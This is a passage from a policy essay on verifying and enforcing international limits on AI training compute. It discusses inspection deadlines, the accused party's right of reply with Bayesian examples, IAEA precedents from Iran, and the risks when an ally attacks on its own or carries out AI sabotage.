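However, the rival could finish a training run while the enforcer waits. The 758 H100s in the earlier calculation needed 39 days for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, but 15,000 would need about two days. If the enforcer is worried about a single run of that size, a month of correspondence is too slow, and it might have to restrict the factory's power or chip supply while it investigates. Cyber sabotage would be faster still, but it is a poor substitute for investigation because it could disable a harmless cloud service and would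 reveal to the rival that the enforcer has access to its computers.

### The right of reply

The enforcer should tell the accused party what it is suspected of and hear its answer before punishing it. An innocent party often has evidence that no monitor can obtain. If the converted factory is a bitcoin mine, the rival can show inspectors the mining machines, which cannot train AI models. Mining payments on bitcoin's public ledger would also help, though they would not prove that the machines earning them are in that building.

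A false answer can be useful too. Iran's explanation of the Parchin building implied that samples should contain certain chemicals, but they did not. Iran also said that it had developed special detonators to prevent explosive accidents, and it listed five accidents, but the IAEA judged that these were unrelated to the detonator work and did not fit its dates.

Suppose the hawkish monitor's report has raised the estimated chance of a breach to 20%, and the enforcer asks to visit the factory. If a guilty rival would refuse 80% of the time and an innocent one 40% of the time to protect military secrets, a refusal doubles the odds of a breach and raises its probability to 33%. That might justify denying a licence but not imposing an embargo. If the rival agrees and the inspectors find no chips, the probability falls below 1%, assuming that inspectors would miss hidden chips one time in ten.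 A rival under an imposed limit may refuse every visit on principle, in which case its refusal should not change the probability.

An accusation shows a guilty party what to remove. More than three years passed between the IAEA's first request to visit the Parchin location and the visit. An enforcer can reduce this risk by collecting satellite images and customs records before it makes the accusation, and by setting a short deadline. Chips are easier to move than a contaminated building, so for AI the deadline may have to be only days away.

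The accused also needs enough detail to answer the accusation, but details such as the factory's meter readings might expose the informant. The enforcer could use decoys here too, or let a neutral expert see the evidence and ask questions on its behalf. If the enforcer can't reveal anything the accused could rebut, it should hesitate to take more than minor, reversible steps.

### When an ally can start the conflict

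All these safeguards work only if the enforcer decides how to respond. An ally can take that choice away by publishing its accusation, which makes caution look like weakness, or by attacking the rival on its own. The rival may then retaliate against both the ally and the enforcer, and the enforcer may have promised to defend the ally.

On 13 June 2025, two weeks after the IAEA's report on Iran, the IAEA told its Board and the Security Council that Israel had launched a military operation against Iran. Israel cited Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and its past concealment. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. Israel determined when Washington had to decide, but the sequence doesn't prove that Israel drew the United States into the conflict, because Washington had its own reasons to want those sites destroyed.

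An ally may rationally attack on evidence that the enforcer would find too weak. In the earlier example, a mistaken strike does 950 units of harm, which gives the enforcer a threshold of 95%. If the enforcer's protection limits the ally's share of that harm to 50 units, and the ally still gains 50 from a justified strike, the ally's threshold is 50%. At 77% or 88%, the ally would attack and the enforcer would not, even if they agreed completely about the facts.

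AI sabotage adds the problem of attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. But if the neighbour secretly disabled the rival's data centre, the rival might blame the enforcer, which has better hackers and a stronger motive. The enforcer could then face retaliation for an operation it never approved. States that cannot compete in AI may be especially tempted to carry out such attacks, since they have less of their own to lose if sabotage becomes common, a point Delaney makes about Russia.

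The enforcer can limit the danger by telling its ally in advance what evidence it requires for each response, and that its promise of defence does not cover an attack the ally starts without its consent. It can also insist on confirming at least one essential fact itself before using force. These conditions make the alliance look less solid to the rival and may weaken deterrence. They may also lead an anxious ally to stop sharing intelligence and act alone, so the enforcer has to offer something in return, such as promptly investigating the ally's warnings and firmly committing to act if they prove correct.
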